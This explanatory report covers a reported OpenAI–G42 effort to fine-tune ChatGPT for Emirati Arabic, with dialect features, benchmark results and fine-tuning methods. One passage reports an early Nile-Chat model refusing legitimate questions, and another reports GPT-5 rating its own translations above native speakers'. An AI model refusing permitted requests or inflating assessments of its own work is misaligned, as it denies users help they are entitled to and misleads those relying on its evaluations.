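# Fine-tuning ChatGPT for Emirati Arabic in the OpenAI–G42 project

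## What are OpenAI and G42 building for the UAE?

In early 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, was working with G42, an artificial intelligence company in Abu Dhabi, on a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It was expected to be fluent in Emirati Arabic, the everyday speech of UAE nationals, which differs in vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation from the formal Arabic of newspapers and schoolbooks. OpenAI would fine-tune an existing model, adjusting it with a comparatively small amount of further training, rather than train a new one.

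The news outlet Semafor first reported the project on 6 February 2026. OpenAI has published no technical account of it, so most public knowledge comes from that article, and some of the article's claims are much better sourced than others.

### The February report

Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, relied on unnamed OpenAI officials and other unnamed people with knowledge of the work. The officials told Semafor only that the version is for the UAE's government, and the more contentious claims came from the other sources.

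| Claim, as of February 2026 | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and G42 are building a ChatGPT tuned to the UAE's language, political outlook and speech restrictions | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
| The country's government will use it | OpenAI officials |
| It should be fluent in the local dialect and may come with content restrictions | Albergotti, with no separate attribution |
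| The UAE hopes it will project a political line consistent with the monarchy's | One unnamed person who worked on the project |
| The global ChatGPT stays available in the UAE, except for content that Emirati law prohibits | Albergotti, with no separate attribution |
| OpenAI can tune a model to a dialect by drawing better on language samples it met in its original training | One unnamed person familiar with the technique |

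The article is a little unclear about how far the project had got. Its headline describes talks between the companies, while its opening sentence describes work already under way. One of the sources had worked on the project, so it had moved beyond negotiation by February. But the parties were still settling the details, and Albergotti wrote about what the final version "is expected" to be.

"For the government" is also vague. Civil servants might use the chatbot to draft letters and summarise files, which mostly requires formal Arabic. Or a ministry might offer it to residents who want to ask about a visa or a fine in the words they would use at a counter. The second use is more likely because fluency in the dialect matters far more for it, but no source has confirmed it.

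The political claim needs the most care because later coverage has repeated it most. It comes from one person and concerns what the UAE hopes for. Albergotti did not report that OpenAI had agreed to it or that anyone had trained a model to do it. He also reported the content restrictions only as a possibility, using the word "may".

The government version is separate from the ordinary ChatGPT that anyone in Dubai can use. For the ordinary version, OpenAI plans to follow local law and tell users when a request runs into a legal restriction. Albergotti gave the hypothetical example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where a question about gay rights might bring up a notice that the request breaks the law. His example was about the global product, not the one G42 and OpenAI were building. On the day the article appeared, OpenAI published *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*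 (2026), a general statement on what it calls localization, meaning the adaptation of its models to a country's language, law and culture. It lists local accents, local laws and cultural norms among the things a locally relevant AI has to respect.

The article's technical remarks are also general. Albergotti wrote that OpenAI does not retrain its models for local markets, because the cost would be prohibitive, and instead adds "new layers" with later training. It is reasonable to infer, though not confirmed, that the UAE version follows this practice. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products*, a short summary of the Semafor story, misreported this general practice as a decision OpenAI had made on this project to cut costs. The Decoder credited Semafor and added no sources of its own, so its summary is not independent confirmation.

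G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, and runs the country's biggest sovereign wealth fund. The company's dealings with OpenAI began on 18 October 2023, when the two agreed to bring OpenAI's models into finance, energy, health care and public services, according to Cabral's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI teams up with Abu Dhabi's G42*. MGX, an investment company that G42 and the state investor Mubadala launched in 2024, was among the buyers of OpenAI shares in October 2025 at a valuation of around $500 billion, though Wamda (2025) noted that the money went to employees and early investors, not to OpenAI. G42 is also a partner in Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts expected in 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*. The site is part of a 5-gigawatt campus, and the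 US government, which controls exports of advanced chips, approved the project, according to Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025).

### The terms: weights, training and two kinds of Arabic

Arabic speakers use two registers. Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) is the language of writing, news and schooling. Arab countries share it, but nobody grows up speaking it. At home people speak dialects, which differ from one country to the next. Emirati Arabic is a variety of Gulf Arabic and has no standard spelling. "What do you want?" is *mādhā turīd?* in MSA, but an Emirati talking to a friend would more likely say *shū tabā?*, which has no words in common with the MSA version. A chatbot can therefore write excellent Arabic and still sound too formal to an Emirati.

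Whether a chatbot picks *mādhā* or *shū* depends on its **weights**. A language model is in essence a very large formula. It takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The weights are the numbers inside the formula, billions of them in a large model. They yield a score for each candidate word, and the model converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose, with invented figures and only two candidates, that *mādhā* scores 2.0 and *shū* scores 0.5:

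probability of *shū* = e^0.5 ÷ (e^0.5 + e^2.0) ≈ 1.65 ÷ (1.65 + 7.39) ≈ 0.18

The model will open with the formal word about four times in five. This preference comes from many weights acting together, not from a single weight that represents "dialect". Changing the preference requires changing some of those weights or the input text.

**Pretraining**, the first and most expensive stage of training, gives the weights their values. Developers run the model through a very large collection of text and have it guess each next word. After each batch of guesses, a program compares them with the actual words and shifts the weights slightly, so that the actual words would have scored higher. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual word. For example, if the next word in a transcript of an Emirati conversation is *shū* and the model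 gave it a probability of 18 per cent, the error is −ln 0.18, or about 1.7. If the model had given it 88 per cent, the error would have been about 0.13. Over trillions of words, the model learns spelling, grammar, a great many facts and the habits of many kinds of writing. It learns well what it sees often, but Arabic is scarce online. Cabral put it at only about 1 per cent of online content in 2023, although more than 400 million people speak it.

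A model straight out of pretraining only continues text. Asked "How do I renew my passport?", it may well reply with more questions, because many web pages list questions like that together. **Post-training** is all the training after pretraining that shapes how the model answers. People write good answers for the model to imitate, or compare two of its answers and mark the better one, and further training adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. After enough of this training, the model answers the passport question with a set of steps, in a helpful tone.

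**Fine-tuning** is post-training an existing model for a particular purpose with a comparatively small set of examples. For Emirati Arabic, the set might be several thousand everyday questions with answers written by Emirati speakers. Each example that uses *shū* where the model scored *mādhā* higher shifts the scores slightly toward *shū*. If the scores end up at 3.0 for *shū* and 1.0 for *mādhā*, the same calculation as before gives *shū* a probability of 88 per cent instead of 18. The method is attractive because the model does not have to relearn things covered in pretraining, such as how to renew a passport. OpenAI has not disclosed what examples it used for the UAE, how many there were, or who wrote them.

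### What has appeared since February

By early December 2026, ten months after the Semafor article, the Emirati version had no known launch, product name or published test of its Arabic. Several products and agreements that look related have appeared in the meantime, and a reader could easily mistake one of them for the finished project.

Seraj, an Arabic model that the G42 company Inception42 launched on 2 July 2026, comes closest to what Albergotti described. It is based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, its intended users include governments, and its makers improved its Arabic by training an existing model further. Aletihad's *Inception42 launches Seraj to advance Arabic AI for government, enterprise applications* (2026) lists weak comprehension of dialects among the faults of earlier models that Seraj is supposed to remedy. But Inception42's partner on Seraj was Microsoft, and the announcement in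 Aletihad does not mention Emirati Arabic in particular or a special ChatGPT. The added training was "mid-training", a further round on curated Arabic material, which Middle East AI News' *Inception42 advances Arabic AI for enterprise with Seraj* describes as covering linguistics, culture, safety scenarios and specialist business content. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft, Inception42 Launch Seraj, a GPT-4.1-Based Arabic AI Model*, the company presents Seraj as a platform for business tasks such as document analysis and translation, not as a general chatbot. Seraj is probably a separate product from the same corporate family, but it shows that a G42 company could adapt an OpenAI model to Arabic and put it on sale within the year.

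Jais 3 followed in October. Inception42 developed it with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, and dialects are its selling point. A photo caption in *Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026) credits the Jais platform with transcribing MSA and the dialects of 19 Arab countries. This aim is much wider than fluency in one dialect, and Jais is the UAE's own line of models, not an OpenAI product.

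On 2 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, in Abu Dhabi and signed four agreements. They cover government work, energy and investment, according to Emarat Al Youm's *خالد بن محمد بن زايد يلتقي سام ألتمان ويشهد توقيع اتفاقيات* (2026), which carries the state news agency's account in Arabic.

The government agreement is the most relevant to the February story. Under Abu Dhabi's Machine-Readable Government initiative, the emirate and OpenAI convert a set of policies and regulations into a form that AI systems can read. When someone applies for a permit or certificate, the system checks the application against the rules and links each assessment to the relevant rule, and an official makes the decision. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, reported that the Department of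 Government Enablement leads the work and that a first pilot, on food imports, is running with the emirate's food safety authority. Abu Dhabi says it aims to become the world's first "AI-native" government. So far the initiative consists of that single pilot, as Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) noted, and the announcement did not say how many services would follow.

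The energy agreement is with ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company. ADNOC will use OpenAI Frontier, a platform on which businesses build and manage AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents* that ADNOC will first use the platform to plan oil and gas fields, and expects to produce a complete development plan in hours instead of months. G42 supplies the computing inside the UAE. The companies did not disclose the price or start date.

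The third agreement, which Mubadala signed with OpenAI and Inception42, covers using AI to analyse investments and assess risk. The fourth runs for five years and commits OpenAI and Inception42 to bringing OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools across the UAE.

None of the published descriptions of these four agreements mentions a model that speaks Emirati Arabic. The five-year agreement would be the natural place for one, since it joins OpenAI to a G42 company and covers government, but this is a guess about the future. The food-import pilot has little need for the dialect, because regulations and application forms are written in formal language. The pilot runs on chips in Emirati data centres through what Stanciuc calls OpenAI's local inference service. Inference means running a finished model, which doesn't change its weights, so a model that runs in Abu Dhabi may be identical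 to one that runs in Texas.

One remark from November does fit the February timetable. In *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, Essaid (2026) reported that a senior Abu Dhabi official said the partnership began early in the year. OpenAI and G42 had been partners since 2023, so the official presumably meant the partnership between the emirate's government and OpenAI, which would have begun at about the time of Semafor's story. The remark is compatible with two projects from the same few months, a chatbot and a system for checking permits, or with one project that changed along the way.

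There is no known denial or cancellation either. The lack of news is weak evidence that the tool is not in use, because a tool for civil servants can go into service without a public launch, and a ministry might announce it only in Arabic or not at all.

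## What makes Emirati Arabic hard for a language model, and how well do models handle it already?

How much fine-tuning the UAE version needs depends on how well OpenAI's models already handle Emirati Arabic. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the strongest models understood Arabic dialects about as well as they understood MSA, but their own replies were less reliable. GPT-5 wrote fluent Gulf Arabic, but it isn't clear that an Emirati would have taken it for Emirati Arabic, and the published tests measure this badly.

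### Sounds, words and grammar

*Ramsa* (Al-Sabbagh, 2026) is a good recent record of how Emiratis talk, with 41 hours of interviews and Emirati television featuring 157 speakers. Several consonants differ from Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) in a regular way. The *j* of MSA can become *y*, so *jadīda* ("new") becomes *yadīda*. The *q* often becomes *g*, as in *ʿugub* for *ʿuqb* ("after"), and in some words it becomes *j*, as in *ṣidj?* ("Really?"). When the listener is a woman, the ending *-ik* ("your") becomes *-ish*.

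Pronunciation matters even for a text-only chatbot, because people who write in dialect often spell words as they say them. Al-Sabbagh's transcribers write *ʿugub*, "after", as عجب. In MSA the same letters spell *ʿajab*, "wonder". In a sentence about someone coming back after sunset, a model has to work out from the other words that عجب means "after".

Many of the most common words also differ from MSA. "Now" is *al-ḥīn* instead of *al-ān*, and "yes" is *hīh* instead of *naʿam*. The question word *shū* can come at the end of a sentence, as in *al-ḥīn hādhī shū?* ("Now, what is this?"). Trade across the Gulf and the Indian Ocean brought loanwords such as *dirīsha* ("window", from Persian), and others come from English, such as *drēwil* ("driver").

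The grammar is easiest to see in one short sentence, "They change a little". Speakers of several dialects translated it for *DIALECTALARABICMMLU* (Altakrori, Habash and colleagues, 2025), where it is an answer to an exam question. The pronunciations below are approximate.

| Variety | "They change a little" | Pronunciation |
|---|---|---|
| MSA | تتغير قليلاً | *tataghayyar qalīlan* |
| Emirati | تتغير شوي | *titghayyar shway* |
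| Egyptian | بتتغير شوية | *bititghayyar shwayya* |

In writing, the Emirati verb is identical to the MSA one, and only the word for "a little" shows that the sentence is in dialect. Egyptian adds *b-* to the verb because the change happens in general. Emirati has the same prefix but normally uses it for the future, as in *matā bitruddūn?* ("When will you be back?"), a question from Al-Sabbagh's recordings. A model that has read far more Egyptian than Emirati could therefore misread an Emirati verb about the future as describing something habitual.

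Emirati Arabic also varies within the country. Linguists distinguish Urban, Bedouin and Mountain (or Shihhi) speech, the last mainly in the northern emirate of Ras Al Khaimah. But 8 of the 14 students whom Al-Sabbagh interviewed described their own speech as mixed, and many said that the boundaries are fading among the young. A single speaker may also alternate between two forms of "we", *niḥn* and *niḥna*. Anyone who fine-tunes a model for the local dialect therefore has to decide which speakers it should sound like.

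### Why there is so little to learn from

There are roughly a million UAE nationals, compared with more than a hundred million people in Egypt. Formal writing, such as newspapers, laws and textbooks, is in MSA and contains almost no Emirati Arabic, so a model has to learn the dialect from sources such as social media posts, song lyrics and subtitles.

Recordings could fill some of the gap, but there are few of them. The largest set that Al-Sabbagh lists, ADI17, has about 112 hours of Emirati speech from YouTube but does not include the speakers' gender or subdialect. Mixat has 14.9 hours of podcasts, and Casablanca has about 6 hours of Emirati. Alsanaa has 4 hours of one man reading a Bedouin heritage text. AlBlooki, Inui and Shehata (2025) built Alsanaa for *ASR Models for Traditional Emirati Arabic* because speech recognition systems had so little of the traditional dialect to learn from.

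With Ramsa, these collections total about 178 hours. Al-Sabbagh's team has transcribed a tenth of Ramsa, which gave 29,301 words from 246 minutes, or about 119 a minute. At that rate, all 178 hours would yield roughly 1.3 million words. Pretraining uses trillions of words, so all public recordings of Emirati would make up at most about one word in a million. OpenAI may well have more Emirati text or speech from other sources.

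Transcribing the recordings takes work too. The best speech recognition model that Al-Sabbagh tried, a version of OpenAI's Whisper, made about 27 word errors for every 100 words in the reference transcript. The subjects are also a poor match for a government chatbot. Ramsa's television programmes cover cooking, old houses, livestock and family memories, and rarely discuss government services such as trade licence renewal.

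Emirati Arabic has no standard spelling, which further reduces the data available for each written form. In a sample reply that another research team published, GPT-5 wrote *ʿugub* as عقب, with the letter for *q*, while the Ramsa transcribers use the letter for *j*. Both spellings are reasonable. But if texts are split evenly between them, a model has half as many examples of each to learn from, and a program that compares spellings counts them as different words.

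Emirati is also missing from some standard research tools. MADAR, a widely used set of parallel sentences, covers MSA and the speech of 25 Arab cities, none of them in the UAE. CAMeL Tools, a popular program for identifying dialects, has no label for any Emirati city either. *AraDiCE* (2025), an earlier test by Mousi, Durrani and colleagues, includes only one Gulf variety. A high score on such tests is little evidence that a model handles Emirati well.

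### How well models understand it

DialectalArabicMMLU, the source of the sentence in the table, is the largest test of understanding that includes Emirati. It has 3,135 multiple-choice questions in 32 subjects, from anatomy to international law. Altakrori and colleagues had the questions translated into five dialects, with reviewers checking the results, and included English and MSA versions for comparison. Each question has four choices, so guessing scores 25 per cent.

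In 2025 the team ran the test on 19 fairly small open-weight models, which have 1 to 13 billion weights that anyone can download. On average they answered 62.8 per cent of the questions correctly in English, 51.9 per cent in MSA and 49.8 per cent in Emirati, so most of the drop from English to Emirati came between English and MSA. Emirati was the easiest of the five dialects, and Moroccan, at 45.0 per cent, was the hardest.

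The small loss is partly due to the translations. In the question about ageing, another answer, "Only for women", uses the formal word *faqaṭ* for "only" in the Emirati version, but the everyday *bas* in the Egyptian, Saudi and Syrian versions. When native speakers graded samples from 1 to 5, the Emirati translations got the lowest average, 3.94, and some of them leaned toward Saudi words. The team then had the Emirati questions revised. In the data it analysed, the Emirati and MSA versions share 61 per cent of their distinct words, compared with 41 per cent for Moroccan and MSA. Exam questions are full of technical terms that hardly change between varieties, so a conversation about a parking fine could be much harder for a model than these scores suggest.

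When the same models had to choose among the five dialects and MSA, they identified Emirati questions correctly only 5.8 per cent of the time, well below the 16.7 per cent expected from guessing. When the models were told the dialect in advance, their scores on the Emirati questions fell by 2.3 points on average. A model can evidently understand a sentence without identifying its dialect, which is enough for answering questions but not for replying in Emirati.

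Larger and newer models score higher. Jais-2-70B, from the UAE's own Jais line, got 68.8 per cent in Emirati and 70.7 per cent in MSA on the same test. *Evaluating Jev on Arabic* (Elsafty, Deußer and colleagues, November 2026) reported that Google's Gemma-4-31B got 75.5 per cent across the five dialects and 79.0 per cent in MSA. The best system in this comparison was Jev, which picks from fixed answers and does not write text. It scored 81.1 per cent in dialect and 84.8 per cent in MSA. The drop from MSA ranged from 1.7 points for Saudi to 7.2 for Moroccan, with Emirati in between. Better models still score lower in dialect than in MSA, but only by a few points.

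Exam questions are a poor test of whether a model understands how Emiratis behave. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) tests this with ArabCulture-Dialogue, a set of 3,471 short conversations about food, weddings, funerals, holidays and other parts of daily life in 13 Arab countries. Each conversation has an MSA version and a version in the country's dialect. An OpenAI model drafted the MSA versions. Twenty-six native speakers, two from each country, then rewrote them and translated them into dialect.

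Each conversation ends with three possible replies, and the model has to pick the one that fits the culture. MBZUAI's *AI can spot the right answer at an Emirati wedding* (2026) describes an Emirati example in which a man carries an incense burner among the guests. The correct reply is that he is perfuming them as an honour. The wrong replies are that he is disinfecting the hall or putting on a folk performance. In early drafts the right reply was sometimes longer than the others or opened with a telltale phrase, so the annotators rewrote all three to match in length and tone.

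GPT-5 picked the right reply 94.3 per cent of the time in MSA and 94.8 per cent in dialect across all 13 countries, so a model this strong understood the dialect as well as MSA.

The paper breaks these scores down by country only for two smaller models, Gemma-2-9B and Hala-9B. The UAE has 283 conversations, 105 of them about customs particular to the country. On those 105, Hala-9B scored 65.7 per cent in MSA and 66.7 per cent in Emirati. On the other 178, it scored 86.5 per cent in MSA and 82.6 per cent in Emirati. Gemma-2-9B scored lower but showed much the same pattern. Both models scored 16 to 21 points lower on questions about local customs, and at most 4 points lower in dialect than in MSA. These models mostly lacked knowledge of the UAE, which more practice with the dialect would not by itself supply.

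Two other tests are closer to the dialect as people use it. In January 2026 the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, published *Alyah*, which has 1,173 items collected by hand from native Emirati speakers. They cover local expressions, greetings, anecdotes, heritage and poetry, where word-for-word translation is of little use. *Alyah* is a better test of Emirati than a translated exam because its material was originally in Emirati. JEEM, as described by Altakrori and colleagues, asks models to caption pictures and answer questions about them in Emirati, Jordanian, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. The models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4V, struggled with dialect-specific content, but GPT-4V dates from 2023, so its results are weak evidence of how current systems perform.

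### How well models speak it

Al Kautsar and colleagues also gave each model an unfinished conversation and asked it to add one line in the dialect of a named country. GlotLID, a program that guesses the language of a text, then checked whether the line was in the right dialect. The scores below, published in 2026, are percentages across all 13 countries.

| Model | Picked the right reply, MSA | Picked the right reply, dialect | Own line matched the requested dialect |
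|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.2 | 93.9 | 50.5 |
| Hala-9B | 77.9 | 73.3 | 1.6 |
| Jais-2-8B | 74.0 | 71.0 | 20.8 |
| ALLaM-7B | 41.8 | 39.8 | 36.3 |

A model can be better than another at understanding dialect but worse at writing it. Hala-9B picked the right reply nearly three times out of four but almost never wrote in the right dialect. ALLaM-7B, a Saudi model, did little better than chance at picking replies, yet it beat every other small model at writing in dialect.

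GPT-5's score of 45.4 per cent is almost no guide to how well it handles Emirati. Every model that the paper lists by country scored zero for the UAE, as well as for Libya, Sudan and Yemen, including three that the team had fine-tuned on its own conversations. When a strong model and a weak one both get zero on 283 conversations, the fault is probably in the marking. GlotLID sorts text by standard language codes, which include one for Gulf Arabic and another for Najdi, the speech of central Saudi Arabia, but none for Emirati alone. The paper gives two explanations for the zeros that aren't quite consistent. In one passage GlotLID labels text "Gulf" where the test accepted only a label for the UAE, and in another it labels text "Najdi" where the correct label was "Gulf".

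Without those four countries, GPT-5's average over the remaining nine is about 66 per cent. GlotLID makes mistakes even on MSA, the easy case. When GPT-5 had to continue a conversation in MSA, GlotLID recognised the result as MSA only 71.8 per cent of the time.

For example, GlotLID labelled one of GPT-5's Emirati lines Najdi. In the line, one of two friends exchanging Eid greetings suggests a round of visits to friends' houses after the morning prayer. It includes *shū rāyik* ("what do you think") and *ʿugub* ("after"), and both *shū* and *ʿugub* appear in Al-Sabbagh's recordings of Emiratis.

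The paper also reports a looser, more informative count, which groups the countries into regions and accepts any dialect from the right region. GlotLID classified 60.9 per cent of GPT-5's lines for Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Yemen as Gulf dialects. This was the lowest of GPT-5's four regional scores (North Africa reached 92.9 per cent), but far above Gemma-2-9B's 27.3 per cent. So GPT-5 can usually produce something recognisable as Gulf Arabic, but GlotLID can't determine whether it sounds like Abu Dhabi or like Riyadh.

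The translation scores support the same conclusion. Al Kautsar and colleagues had models translate the conversations from MSA into each dialect, and measured how far each translation departed from MSA on a scale from 0 to 1. The human translations averaged 0.61, and so did GPT-5's. Hala-9B's averaged 0.06, meaning its output was mostly still MSA. Falling back into MSA is therefore no longer GPT-5's main problem. The remaining risk is that it writes in the dialect of a neighbouring country.

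The paper reports separate translation scores for the UAE, including BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 scored 0.486 going from Emirati into MSA and 0.361 going from MSA into Emirati, compared with 0.276 for all the dialects together. Its score into Emirati was the second highest of the 13, after Egyptian, but part of that score comes from overlap between the two varieties. Written Emirati shares so many words with MSA that a model can match some of the human translation while barely changing the text. Qwen3-8B, which wrote hardly any dialect, also got its second-highest score on Emirati.

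GPT-5 also graded the translations, including its own, from 1 to 5. For using the right dialect in Emirati, it gave itself 4.5, ALLaM-7B 3.2 and Qwen3-8B 1.4. The ranking is believable, but the high score for itself is less so, because across all the dialects GPT-5 gave its own translations 4.5 overall and the native speakers' translations 3.9. It also scored Gemini's translations above the native speakers', so bias toward its own output is not the whole explanation. The native speakers had instructions to translate freely, as people talk, and GPT-5 may have marked their translations down for straying from the original wording.

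The researchers compared a sample of GPT-5's marks with human ones. For GPT-5's own Emirati translations, the two differed on average by 0.04 points for meaning and 0.76 for fluency, the widest fluency gap among the four dialects they checked. For Qwen3-8B's Emirati translations, they differed by 3.4 points for fluency, out of a possible 4. Humans checked only the marks for meaning and fluency, not those for using the right dialect, which matter most for the Emirati project.

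Few results exist for newer models, and none isolates Emirati. *Beyond Fluency* (August 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 on 31 prompts in Saudi dialect about things that people learn by living in Saudi Arabia and can't easily look up. The annotators counted 466 errors, or nearly four per answer if each model answered each prompt once. Mixing languages was common enough to need its own error category. Elsafty and colleagues compared twelve systems, including an OpenAI decision service that carries the model name GPT-6 Luna. On tasks with text that people originally wrote in dialect, such as spotting sarcasm or naming the dialect, it had the best average score, 53.4 out of 100. That still leaves plenty of room for improvement, and the service only picks answers. No score for spoken-style Emirati is known for any OpenAI model after GPT-5, so the model that OpenAI is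 tuning for the UAE could be a good deal better than these results suggest.

### Why understanding comes more easily

A reader can skip a word and still get the point. Multiple choice makes the task easier still, because the model only has to pick the right answer from three or four options. *Beyond MCQ*, by Bhatti and Alam, converts Arabic cultural questions from multiple choice to open-ended ones, in MSA and several dialects. Al Kautsar and colleagues cite it as evidence that models score lower when they have to produce the answer themselves.

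A single formal word in a friendly sentence is enough to make it sound odd, so a model has to choose the Emirati form consistently. Suppose that a reply has ten places where Emirati and MSA differ, and that the model chooses the Emirati form 90 per cent of the time at each. If the choices were independent, the whole reply would be in Emirati only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of ten). A real model would do better, because one dialect word makes the next more likely.

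Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026), in *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, manually graded translations of 100 English sentences into Egyptian Arabic, scoring meaning and dialect separately. EuroLLM-9B, a European model, scored 93.0 out of 100 for meaning but 36.4 for dialect. Its translations conveyed the meaning but used the wrong kind of Arabic. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller relative of the model behind Seraj, scored about 96 on both.

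Performance also depends on whether the prompt names the dialect. When Jon and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini to translate into "Arabic", its output scored 6.6 on BLEU (here on a scale from 0 to 100) against the Qatari reference translations. When they named the Qatari dialect, the score rose to 14.0. For Egyptian, it rose from 6.0 to 23.6. The model could produce both dialects but defaulted to MSA. For Omani, though, naming the dialect lowered the score from 21.0 to 18.6, perhaps because those reference translations were already close to MSA. The test did not include Emirati, so the nearest guides are the neighbouring Qatari and Omani dialects, for which naming the dialect had opposite effects.

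One possible explanation is that models translate dialect into MSA internally. *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* (Sallouh, Popovič and Färber, 2026) looked for signs of this in five models. Each layer of a model turns every word into a long list of numbers. The researchers fed in the same travel phrases in MSA and 25 city dialects, and checked at each layer whether the numbers for a dialect word resembled those of its own dialect or those of another variety. If the models were translating into MSA, the numbers for words from every dialect would become more like those for MSA.

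About 30 per cent of the comparisons came out closer to another variety, but no single variety, including Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), accounted for this, and the share hardly changed from layer to layer. The dialects overlapped heavily, though the models still distinguished them to some extent. The evidence is limited because the models were small or old, the phrases came from one subject, and none were Emirati. Still, it counts against the idea that a model has to pass through MSA to handle a dialect.

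Sallouh and colleagues suggest that the preference for MSA arises elsewhere. MSA makes up most of the Arabic in pretraining and in the example answers used later. Post-training may also have rewarded formal replies. MSA also has an advantage because it has one spelling for each word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model about to write "now" gives the MSA form *al-ān* a probability of 45 per cent and the Emirati forms *ilḥīn* and *ilḥīna* 30 and 25 per cent. The MSA form is the most likely single word, even though the Emirati forms total 55 per cent. Chatbots usually add some randomness to the choice, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

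The paper did not test which of these causes matters most. All of them concern what a model tends to write, which further training can change. But more Gulf Arabic in general won't teach a model to tell Emirati from neighbouring dialects, so the training examples for that would have to come from Emiratis.

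## How does fine-tuning teach a model a dialect?

Developers fine-tune a chatbot for a dialect by training it on good answers written in that dialect, and often on pairs of better and worse answers, until it uses the dialect's words by default. Published attempts with Arabic have had mixed results. After training on a few thousand examples, a Saudi model wrote Saudi dialects fairly convincingly, but a few thousand conversations spread over 13 dialects barely improved a Google model. The outcome seems to depend heavily on how much of the dialect was already in the model's pretraining data. OpenAI's method reportedly also relies on the model having seen the dialect in pretraining.

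### Collecting and checking examples

Each training example pairs a request with a good answer. People can write these pairs, or a language model can generate them for people to check.

Producing dialect data carefully by hand is slow. Al Kautsar and colleagues built ArabCulture-Dialogue, a set of conversations from 13 countries. They recruited only people who had lived in their country for more than ten years, trained them in workshops and barred them from using language models. One annotator put each conversation into dialect, another checked it, and the team then inspected 50 conversations per country. Despite these checks, some of the dialect followed the sentence structure of the formal original too closely. The set cost about $10,000, or roughly $3 per conversation, and its Emirati part has just under 13,000 words.

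Generated examples are far more plentiful. *Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM* (Barmandah, 2025) used 5,466 synthetic pairs, half in Najdi and half in Hijazi, the speech of western Saudi Arabia. *Nile-Chat* (Shang, Abdine and colleagues, 2025) assembled 1.85 million examples for Egyptian Arabic, many of them English requests and answers that Anthropic's Claude had translated. The team preferred Claude to GPT-4o because Claude's Egyptian sounded more natural. The team also used GlotLID, the language-guessing program, to remove anything that wasn't Egyptian from some of the existing collections it drew on.

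GlotLID can't do the same for Emirati because it has no Emirati label. If a model generated Emirati examples with Saudi or Kuwaiti phrases mixed in, Emiratis would have to find those phrases by hand. Existing collections don't solve this either. *Jais 2* (2026) describes the dialect data for the UAE's own Jais models as grouping Emirati, Kuwaiti and Qatari under the label "Gulf Arabic". Such data can teach a model to sound Gulf, but the labels don't help it distinguish Emirati from Kuwaiti.

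### Learning from good answers

In supervised fine-tuning, a program splits each answer into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model predict each token from the request and the tokens before it. Training reduces the loss, which is the average error per token:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the request, yᵢ is the i-th token of the answer, N is the number of tokens in the answer, and p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Pretraining uses the same kind of error, but on any text. In fine-tuning, developers often calculate the error only on the answer. Shang and colleagues did this, so their training did not also teach the model to write users' questions.

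Suppose the answer is تتغير شوي (*titghayyar shway*), "They change a little", and each word is one token. The first word is spelled as in MSA, so the model has little to learn from it. For the second word, the model might expect the formal *qalīlan* and give *shway* a probability of only 0.02. The loss for that token would be −ln 0.02, or 3.91. If training on many similar examples raises the probability to 0.6, the loss falls to −ln 0.6, or 0.51.

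As in pretraining, the program adjusts the weights after each batch to lower the loss. The upward push on the correct word's score equals 1 minus the word's probability. For *shway*, the push falls from 0.98 at the start to 0.4 once the probability reaches 0.6. Training also lowers the score of every other candidate in proportion to its probability, so the score of *qalīlan*, the word the model rates most likely, falls most. The model therefore changes most where its predictions differ from the example. Since written Emirati shares so many words with MSA, a good part of each answer teaches the model nothing about the dialect.

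### Learning from preferences

A model that has learned only by imitation may still slip into formal Arabic halfway through an answer or pick up new faults. People who tried an early version of Nile-Chat found that it refused legitimate questions, mixed too much English into its Arabic and ignored instructions about length. Shang and colleagues corrected these faults by training the model further on pairs of answers to the same request, one better and one worse.

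They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. It compares the model throughout with a frozen copy from before this round:

loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln(p(better) ÷ p₀(better)) − ln(p(worse) ÷ p₀(worse)) ] )

The probabilities p come from the model being trained, and p₀ from the frozen copy. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and equals 0.5 at zero. With a larger β, a smaller departure from the frozen copy is enough to lower the loss.

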